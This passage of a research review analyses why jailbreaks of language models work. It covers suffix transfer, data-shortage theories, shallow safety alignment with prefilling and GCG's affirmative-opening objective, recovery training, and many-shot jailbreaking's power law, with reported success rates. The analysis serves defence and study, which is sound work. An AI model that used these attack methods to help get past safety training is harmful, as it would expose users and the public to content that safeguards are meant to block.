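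### Four explanations

Of the explanations for why suffixes transfer, shared training data is the closest to the image theories. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of one dataset. Ball and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues also traced transfer in simple image models to properties of the data.

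Language models are trained on much of the same web text, so if this account is right, suffixes should transfer widely. They often don't, even between the two sizes of Llama 2. The Llama 2 result is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because the suffixes barely worked on the model they were made for. The low transfer rates in Du and colleagues' table are harder to reconcile with the account.

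Training on the same chat models' outputs could explain some cases. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which might be why Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on GPT-3.5. Angell and colleagues showed experimentally that this kind of training can increase transfer. Image attackers use the same idea when they train a substitute network to copy a target's answers and then attack the substitute. Yet in Du and colleagues' tests, suffixes found on Vicuna succeeded on only 2% of requests to GPT-3.5, while those found on Llama-3-8B, which has no such obvious link to GPT-3.5, succeeded on 14%. OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 since 2023, so this isn't a clean comparison.

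Shared data and distillation each make models more alike, so both could help suffixes transfer by giving models similar representations. Demontis and colleagues proposed a comparable explanation for classifiers, that attacks transfer better when the two models' gradients are similar.

Two models can be alike in this sense and still store the same information in different coordinates, because the neighbour measure ignores rotation. This helps explain why, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), changes to an image's pixels transferred between classifiers but changes to a classifier's internal activations hardly did. A suffix is like the pixel change because it is an input, which each model converts into its own coordinates.

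The remaining explanation is that the models had similar safety training. If this were the main cause, suffixes should transfer best between models that learned to refuse in the same way, but Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer among preference-optimised models. Safety training seems to determine how hard the target model is to break, whichever model the suffix was found on.

The refusal direction could help explain why suffixes transfer. If refusal in most models depends largely on one direction in their activations, a suffix that weakens the corresponding direction in each could work on models that have little else in common. Image classifiers have no close counterpart, because attacks on them start from many different classes, while jailbreaks are all meant to prevent refusal.

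I think the target's safety training explains most of the variation between targets, and similar representations best explain why one source works better than another on the same target. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one base model different safety training, and giving models with different bases the same safety training. If representations matter more than safety training, suffixes should transfer better between the models that share a base, provided the attack works on every source.

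## Is the weakness a shortage of training data?

Safety training largely determines how hard a language model is to break, so models may be weak because they have had too little of it. The corresponding theory for images starts from a proof by Schmidt and colleagues about two overlapping clouds of points.

### Two clouds of points

Each input in their proof is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of 1 or −1. Inputs with label 1 scatter around a point $\theta$, and inputs with label −1 scatter around $-\theta$. The numbers in $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, while the noise on each has a much larger standard deviation, of order $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from labelled examples.

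Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every number in $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with only one example can multiply it by its label, use the result as weights, and classify new inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. For a new input with label 1, the sum has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the learner is almost always right.

Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.25. The best attack pushes each number against the sign of its weight, which lowers the sum by 0.25 times the total size of the weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, so the attack lowers the sum by about 10,200 and the learner gets about half of the inputs wrong. If the learner averages four examples, the noise in the weights halves, the attack lowers the sum by only about 5,400, and errors become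 rare again.

In general, the number of examples $n$ needed to withstand changes of size $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d ,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With 100 times as many dimensions, a learner needs about ten times as many examples to withstand the attack, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The proof of the lower limit uses a single fixed change per class, which fools any classifier on a large share of new inputs. A shortage of data could therefore produce attacks that work on many inputs and transfer between models.

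The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers are all 1 or −1, like the pixels of a nearly black-and-white picture. A classifier can round each attacked number back to its original value, and one training example is enough to withstand any change smaller than 1 to each number. Text is discrete too, but rounding doesn't help against a token-level attack, because the attacker replaces one valid token with another.

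For images, the extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes of answer when the input changes. Only the first part requires labels to measure, so unlabelled images can help reduce the second. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in performance between adversarially trained classifiers and ordinary ones on unaltered inputs.

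### What counts as an example

For an image classifier, $n$ is the number of labelled pictures. For a language model, it could be the number of tokens, documents or safety-training conversations, or even the number of examples in one prompt.

It is also unclear where the examples should come from. Schmidt and colleagues assume that each attacked input starts as an ordinary sample from the same source as the training data. But someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot chooses both the request and its wording, and can look for combinations that are rare in the training data.

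The number of safety examples seems to matter little. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made models about as safe as a full set of 40,000. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), 500 examples from a set of 80,000 gave strong robustness. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that a quarter to a half of its attack examples usually worked about as well as all of them. None of these figures is a sample complexity in Schmidt and colleagues' sense, because the tests didn't measure the worst case over a fixed perturbation set.

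Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, a model trained on several kinds of jailbreak resisted two unfamiliar attacks better than one trained on 63,000 examples from a single collection. The varied set was somewhat larger, but size is unlikely to be the reason if 500 examples are nearly enough. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) found that models are vulnerable even to prompts produced with no adversarial aim. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks that a model has to recognise a known risk in unfamiliar wording.

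### Prompts that training never covered

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) built a statistical theory of this kind of gap. They split each prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). In "Tell me how to make a cake", the cake recipe is the concept and "Tell me how to" is the query. The attacker can change only the query. They assume the concept alone determines which replies are possible, and the query only changes how probable each one is. They also assume training text contains only some of the prompts that make sense. For example, a question about James Bond followed by random symbols may appear nowhere on the internet, but a person would still understand it.

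Their first theorem covers prompts that do come from the training distribution. It measures the difference between the model's replies and those in the world that produced its training text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On prompts about harmful concepts, the average difference is at most

$$\frac1\alpha\big(\hat R+\varrho\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of training prompts with a harmful concept, $\hat R$ is the average difference on the training prompts, and $\varrho$ is an allowance that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If $\hat R+\varrho$ is 0.01 and one prompt in ten is harmful, the limit is 0.1, so the model imitates harmful text closely. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the limit is 10, which is no limit at all. More pretraining data therefore makes a model better at writing harmful replies too, at least on topics that are common in the data.

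The theorem gives no guarantee for prompts outside the training distribution. For those, Su and colleagues assume that the model still gives meaningful replies, and that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without removing them. They then prove that an attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a+\sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible replies, and $\epsilon$ is how far the attacker can shift the reply probabilities by changing the query. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ rises with the number of harmful replies. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the region that is safe against every permitted query.

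Suppose there are 1,001 possible replies, 81 of them harmful, and a jailbreak succeeds if the harmful replies have at least a 10% chance in total. The paper's approximate formula gives $a=-2.1$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma_s=1$, the attacker succeeds at least 85% of the time, compared with 2% at $\epsilon=0$. But if $\gamma_s$ is 7, the lower bound on the success rate falls below zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees any chance of success. Safety training is meant to concentrate models in the safe region, so $\gamma_s$ could be far larger than 7. The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is therefore too strong.

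The theorem also takes $\epsilon$, the attacker's effect on the output, as given instead of deriving it from how far a prompt lies from the training data. That effect is what a theory of unfamiliar prompts most needs to explain.

Su and colleagues conclude that models need many more safe replies to choose from, and that human writers can't supply enough of them. They changed the training objective instead. Ordinary preference training penalises a model for drifting from its earlier replies, including harmful ones. For harmful requests, their version penalises drift from what the earlier model would write if the request came with a reminder to behave ethically. Across eleven tests, this cut the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% without additional examples.

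*Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) states as a lemma that safety training covers strictly less than pretraining does. This gap is related to what other researchers call mismatched generalisation.

### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attacks

A more specific data question is how long the suffixes used in adversarial training need to be. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies a small model that learns from examples in its prompt. The model is a single attention layer without the exponentials that ordinary attention uses. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, where $w$ is a hidden list of weights that differs from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

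The attacker adds $M$ more pairs and moves each added $x_i$ by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, while its $y_i$ stays the same. The limit is necessary because, as Fu and colleagues note, earlier work by Anwar and colleagues showed that an attacker with no limit can succeed by changing a single example. If the model trains against suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and then faces suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$, its error is at most of order

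$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4 .$$

To protect against a suffix of length 100, the model therefore needs to train on suffixes of length about $\sqrt{100}=10$, which makes the ratio in brackets 1. For a suffix of length 400, a training length of 20 gives the same ratio. The result assumes that suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt and that $\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt d$.

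Keeping the ratio fixed stops this limit from growing with the length of the attack but doesn't make the limit small. The table applies the full theorem to prompts with $N=100$ examples, $d=20$, independent inputs with variance 1, $\epsilon=\sqrt{20}$ and attacks of length 100. The last column gives the model's average answer on an unattacked prompt as a share of the correct one.

| Training suffix length | Upper limit on error | Average answer, as a share of the correct one |
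|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,802 | 83% |
| 5 | 951 | 47% |
| 10 | 240 | 22% |
| 20 | 67 | 8% |
| 100 | 40 | 1% |

In this setting, a model that always answers 0 has an average error of 10, whatever the attacker does. The theorem's limit can never fall below 40, so the theorem can't show that a trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt. As the last column shows, the training works here by pushing every answer towards 0. This resembles a chatbot that becomes harder to jailbreak by refusing more requests of all kinds.

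### The check on real models

Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. For GCG, the correlation between attack success and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training, was above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut GCG's success rate by at least 30% even for suffixes of 120 tokens. That training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

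The correlation is better evidence for the practical advice than for the square root. If longer attacks work better and training on longer attacks helps, attack success would also correlate with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Testing the square root would require comparing how well different formulas fit the same results.

For other suffix attacks, the correlation was absent on some models, in several cases because training had already cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. PAIR, the rewording attack, succeeded on 84% of requests to Vicuna before training and on 42% to 55% afterwards. Training on longer suffixes didn't lower this further, so suffix length measures the amount of training only for one family of attacks.

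*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the regression model to training on altered embeddings and proves that allowing larger alterations during training lowers the upper bound on error.

### How many prompts, and how long

He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, count two kinds of data separately in a similar regression task, the number of training prompts $m$ and the number of examples in each prompt $t$. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. A family that fits random labels easily can also learn accidents of its training data, so its error on new data may be much higher than its training error. Without attacks, their bound on the complexity shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{mt}$. If an attacker can move the inputs in a prompt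 by a total distance of $\epsilon$, the bound grows by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/t}-\epsilon/\sqrt t}.$$

With $d=25$, $t=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, the factor is 3.3, so compensating for it takes about 11 times as many training prompts. With 400 examples in each prompt, the factor falls to 1.5. The bound holds only for $\epsilon$ below $\sqrt t-\sqrt d$, which is 5 when each prompt has 100 examples. Replacing one input with another random one typically moves it by about 7, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who replaces even one input in a hundred.

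The bound grows further if the model learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt. This increase is larger for stronger attacks and doesn't shrink as prompts get longer. In simulations with $d=5$ and 309 training prompts, models with these vectors had a larger gap between training error and error on new prompts. Models with rotary encoding, a fixed way of marking positions, had a gap similar to that of a model with no position information.

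### From regression to refusal

Fu and colleagues argue that their regression model is a reasonable substitute for a language model because in both cases the attacker changes vectors at the end of the input. They represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, so replacing one token with another moves its vector a distance of $\sqrt2$. But their result on suffix length assumes distances of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the vector. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would be about 179. The comparison works better for embeddings, where the distance between two tokens grows with the number of dimensions.

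A larger difference is that the regression model learns its task from the examples in the prompt, which the attacker corrupts. A chatbot learned to refuse during training, and a gibberish suffix contains no examples. The regression model also trains only on attacked prompts, so it is penalized relatively little for always answering 0, whereas adversarial training for chatbots also includes ordinary conversations.

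The simplified attention weights also don't have to add up to one, so adding tokens doesn't automatically reduce the weight on the request. GCG suffixes seem to work partly by reducing that weight, and a theory without this competition for attention can't predict how many tokens an attack needs.

*RAPO* (2026) uses a closer substitute, in which the label is whether to refuse. Each prompt mixes one harmful concept with $k$ harmless ones, and the model reasons about them step by step, treating its own steps as examples to learn from. According to the theorem, the safety reasoning has to get longer as $k$ grows. In this theory, a model needs to reason longer about a more elaborate jailbreak, whereas Schmidt and colleagues' learner needs more training examples.

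## Why do the first words of a reply decide the rest?

Most examples of refusal in safety data refuse from the first word, so they teach a model how to begin its reply to a harmful request but not what to do once a harmful reply is under way. Most optimised attacks exploit this by targeting only the first few words of the reply.

### Aiming at the opening

An attacker usually can't search for a prompt that produces a particular harmful reply, because they don't know what the reply would say. Instead they pick an affirmative opening $o$, a few words that agree to the request $x$, and search for a suffix $s$ that minimises

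$$L(s)=-\log p(o\mid x,s).$$

GCG minimises a loss of this form, which researchers call a surrogate objective because it stands in for the harmful reply the attacker wants.

The surrogate works because a model chooses each token by reading the prompt and the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply $h$ is therefore a product:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_2\mid x,h_1)\;p(h_3\mid x,h_1,h_2)\cdots$$

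Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and never turns harmful after refusing. In the other 0.1% of cases, it continues harmfully 80% of the time, so harm occurs in 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.08% of replies. If an attacker fixes the opening so that the model can't begin with a refusal, harm occurs in 80% of replies, a thousand times as many, even though the model's behaviour after the opening hasn't changed.

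An attacker could also ask repeatedly until a harmful reply appears. Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities, makes this faster. If the model had only two possible openings, doubling the temperature would turn odds of 999 to 1 in favour of refusing into about 32 to 1, and about 2.5% of replies would be harmful.

A shared opening also helps explain why universal suffixes work. Replies to 100 different harmful requests have little text in common, but they can all start with the same few words of agreement. Raising an opening's probability from one in 1,000 to nearly one takes about 10 bits of control. Five or six tokens would supply that much by Fort's rough estimate.

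### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training *shallow* if it changes a model's behaviour mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. In their tests on 330 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made it begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how text continues after a refusal, so safety training could make it look safe just by changing how its replies begin.

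To see whether safety training had done only this, they compared the chat model with its base model one token at a time. They gave both models a harmful request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer $y$, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

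The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly. It would be about 3 if there were only two possible tokens and the chat model gave one of them a probability of 99.9% while the base model gave it 5%. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to 0.5.

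Qi and colleagues then started the chat model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. With no tokens supplied, the rate of harmful replies was close to zero. It rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect comes from the first five tokens, but even with 40, over 40% of replies were not harmful, so safety training has some effect later in the reply.

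Retraining attacks also mainly change how a reply begins. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the chat model's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most for the first few tokens. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and left later predictions almost free to change. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

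### What a one-step classifier lacks

In a language model, each token of the reply becomes input for the next step, so changing one token changes the input to every later step. This weakness, called autoregressive commitment, doesn't require any step to be unusually sensitive. Even a perfectly smooth model with no overlapping features might continue a harmful reply that someone else had started, because coherent text usually continues as it began. An image classifier has no counterpart to this weakness, because it computes its label once and the label never becomes part of its input. The image theories explain how a change to the input $x$ can change that single output $f(x)$.

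One can still treat every possible reply as a class, as Fort does. In the example, the harmful classes would then rise from 0.08% to 80% of the total probability. But a theory based only on these totals can't explain why changing a few tokens was enough, because that depends on the order in which the model produces tokens.

The image theories can still apply to the first words of a reply. Choosing between refusal and agreement is close to a two-class problem, and excessive linearity, interference between features or a dominant suffix could each explain why the model chooses wrongly. These theories don't explain why that one choice has so much effect on the rest of the reply.

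### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace shallowness to the examples that models learn from. People who write example replies almost never start a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it almost never gets a low rating for continuing a harmful opening. In the example above, teaching the model to always recover from a bad opening would lower the harm rate by only 0.08 percentage points.

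Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that training usually penalises a model for drifting from its base version, so it can become safe with the smallest penalty by changing only a few tokens. Refusals are also very uniform. For 50 harmful requests, every refusal from Llama 2 began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". Preference data, which pair a better reply with a worse one, may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the difference between the two replies is often concentrated in their early tokens.

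Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallowness follows from the training objective itself. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. The contribution of position $t$ to the training gradient is

$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A position therefore affects training only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first $k$ tokens always settle whether a reply is harmful, every later position contributes exactly zero, however much data or training time the developer adds.

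The opening of a real reply probably doesn't completely determine whether the reply is harmful. In the example, a fifth of the replies that don't open with a refusal still turn out harmless. Young measures a position's influence by how much of the variation in harm it accounts for. By that measure, the opening has about 80% of the influence and later tokens about 20%, so the gradient at later tokens is weak but not zero.

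Young also accepts that training the opening changes later tokens too, because all positions share the same weights, but argues that these changes have nothing to do with harm. That argument covers only replies the model would write itself, and an attacker who fixes the opening creates a reply the model would almost never write.

A test by Bach and colleagues suggests that the later changes do matter. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting, not harmful words. With four opening tokens fixed, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. The method exaggerates whatever safety training changed, so the chat model must have kept some useful difference from the base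 model after the fourth token, but one too weak to stop the harmful reply.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first words of a reply decide the rest because the base model can already finish a refusal. Once a reply starts with "I cannot", the base model predicts the following tokens confidently, so they give little training signal. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of each later token, training leaves the later positions almost unchanged.

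In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At 0.5, the signal that pushes up the correct token's score is still half its maximum. The theorem may therefore explain why a model learns later tokens more slowly, but not why it would barely learn them at all.

### When loss and success come apart

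The affirmative opening is only a stand-in for the harmful reply, and the two can come apart. The chance that a suffix succeeds is

$$\sum_{o} p(o\mid x,s)\;p(\text{harm}\mid x,s,o),$$

where the sum covers every possible opening $o$. The surrogate objective raises the first factor for one chosen opening and ignores everything else.

Suppose one suffix makes the chosen opening 60% likely, but the model then refuses nine times out of ten. Its loss is 0.5, and it succeeds 6% of the time. Another suffix makes the chosen opening only 5% likely but makes other agreeing openings 50% likely, and the model follows any of these openings with harmful content 80% of the time. Its loss is 3.0, and it succeeds 44% of the time. A search guided by the loss would choose the first suffix. This may partly explain why some suffixes still work on many requests even though the search that found them is counted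 as failed because of their high loss.

A model can agree to a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) fixed the first six tokens of each reply, then measured the attack's success rate in two ways. The first counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the second used a trained judge. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 73.1% by the first method and 22.9% by the second. Against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which has weaker safety training, the rates were 92.1% and 92.5%.

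Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to the two methods' different thresholds. Such a gap can arise when a model begins by agreeing and then writes something harmless without using a refusal phrase. If Llama 3.1 often does this, an attack that only gets the model to begin by agreeing will look much stronger than it is.

### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of training the model to change course. They made 256 training examples in which a reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches abruptly to a refusal. In half of the training steps, the refusal came at the start as usual. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests. The table gives attack success rates on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

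| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, a third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model rose on later tokens, as intended, and the model's score for following ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, although fixing the opening now rarely did. A suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole reply, so it can keep influencing later tokens. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that universal suffixes do more than produce an affirmative opening.

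Recovery training also protects best against attacks that resemble its training examples. Lyu and colleagues placed harmful text partway through a refusal instead of at the start, and the model often abandoned the refusal. They then compared three ways of further training the Llama 2 chat model. The recovery examples all contained 50 tokens of harmful text, and the table shows attack success rates for 25 and 100 tokens.

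| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Partway through, 25 tokens | Partway through, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 random places | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper safety training helps but isn't enough, and that a model should also learn to abandon a harmful reply wherever the harmful text begins. Their method is adversarial training with partial replies, instead of prompts, as the perturbations. Like other adversarial training, it protects less well against perturbations unlike those used in training. Harmful text at the start of a reply still succeeds about 21% of the time when it is twice as long as in training. The method also cut GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%,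 but that comparison didn't include a model trained to recover only from harmful text at the start, so it doesn't show whether varying the position of the harmful text caused the improvement.

Young's theory predicts how hard recovery should be. Suppose the base model would start to refuse at some point in a harmful reply with probability $p_0$, and training adds a reward of size $\beta$ for doing so. The best possible model then refuses there with probability

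$$\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\beta\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $\beta=5$, a 1% chance of recovery becomes 60%, but a chance of one in a million becomes only about one in 7,000. Recovery is therefore harder to teach where the base model would almost never recover. A stronger reward also moves the model further from its base version, which may make it less capable. Young notes that stopping halfway may sometimes be worse than finishing the reply and adding context.

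Some newer models are less vulnerable from the start. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that fixing the opening of the reply succeeded on only 6.74% of requests to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and that a new training method cut this to 1.86%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Llama 2 results, which come from different requests.

### Deciding before answering

A defender can also use the influence of the first words on the rest of the reply. Gu and colleagues limited the first token to those that usually begin the model's refusals, which for Llama 2 means "I". They report that this greatly reduced harmful replies across several jailbreaks and had little effect on ordinary use. A token such as "I" can also begin a helpful answer, so it doesn't force a refusal.

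*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to assess the user's intention and write down a decision to comply or refuse before replying. The training rewarded the model for writing the correct decision, so no judge had to read the reply. On attacks spread over several messages, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. Asking for the assessment and decision without this training raised the shares to 66.3% and 71.8%.

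The gains came with more needless refusals. On one test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

The decision controls the reply much as an opening does. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. Training changed the models' predictions mainly in the assessment and decision, and much less in the reply. Reasoning first therefore gives the model some text to base its decision on and moves the decisive tokens ahead of the reply, but the reply still depends on a few tokens. An attacker who could write the decision could presumably control the reply. This may be one reason why reasoning makes models more vulnerable when attackers can access it, as Wu and Xiang found.

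Reasoning models can learn shortcuts of their own. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that these models' safety training often relies on superficial formatting and wording, and that their safety can collapse when the prompt template changes.

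## Do long prompts full of examples work by teaching the model?

An attacker who can write the first words of a model's reply can often steer the rest. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes none of the reply but can make a compliant opening likely by using a long prompt. The prompt contains a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and it ends with the question the attacker wants answered. This method relies on in-context learning, the same ability that lets a chatbot follow a format after a user shows it a few samples.

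### Success rises with the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a model with no safety training to write harmful questions and answers, then shuffled them and formatted them as a conversation. They mainly tested these prompts on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The table shows how often it gave a harmful reply to the final question, according to a classifier that was about 98% accurate on hand-labelled replies.

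| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Milder misbehaviour took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies after about eight examples of insults. With around 128 examples, Claude 2.0 and four other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, almost always gave psychopathic answers to a yes-or-no personality test.

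The examples don't have to cover the subject of the final question. The attack failed on questions about deception when every example was about discrimination, but when the examples covered every category except deception, it worked about as well as with matching examples. In most other categories, leaving out the subject of the final question weakened the attack, but success still rose with the number of examples. The model seems to learn whatever the examples have in common, which is the assistant's willingness to answer if the subjects vary enough.

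### A power law

Counting harmful replies reveals little while the rate is near zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of a given harmful answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. With $n$ examples, its average followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K .$$

Here $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast the examples take effect, and $K$ is a floor. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line of slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes. With $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, the answer has a probability of about one in 22,000 with one example, 0.7% with four, 8% with 16 and 29% with 64.

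For yes-or-no questions, the negative log-likelihood closely tracks the probability of misbehaving. For longer answers, it was in the hundreds because an answer can be worded in so many ways. Part of its fall may therefore come from the model learning the style of the examples rather than becoming more willing to comply.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples and had a larger $\alpha$. Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) suggests this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning. But in an older family of models, a formula with the same slope $\alpha$ for every size fitted the results on two sets of ordinary questions well.

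Safety training raised $C$ but didn't reduce $\alpha$. Anil and colleagues got the same result when they trained models specifically to reply harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples. In the example above, if $C$ doubles to 20, an attacker needs 64 examples instead of 16 to reach 8%. Freeman and colleagues' arithmetic training also delayed the failure, which then took thousands of copies of a false equation instead of a few.

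Anil and colleagues found that performance on harmless tasks also improves with the number of examples along power laws. They tested the model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0 on six sets of questions about logic, trivia and common sense. The result fits the idea that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning, but it is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

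They also showed how attention could produce a power law. Suppose one attention head averages a vector from each example and the reply depends only on that average. As $n$ grows, the average approaches a fixed value and its squared error shrinks like $1/n$. The gap between the expected probability of a harmful reply and its limit then also shrinks like $1/n$. This gives $\alpha=1$ for every model, so it can't explain why larger Claude models had steeper slopes.

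### Updating on the examples

According to the Bayesian explanation, the model infers from the text so far what kind of assistant is speaking. Internet text comes from many kinds of writers, and predicting the next word well requires inferring which kind wrote the text. The examples in the prompt are evidence that this assistant complies with harmful requests.

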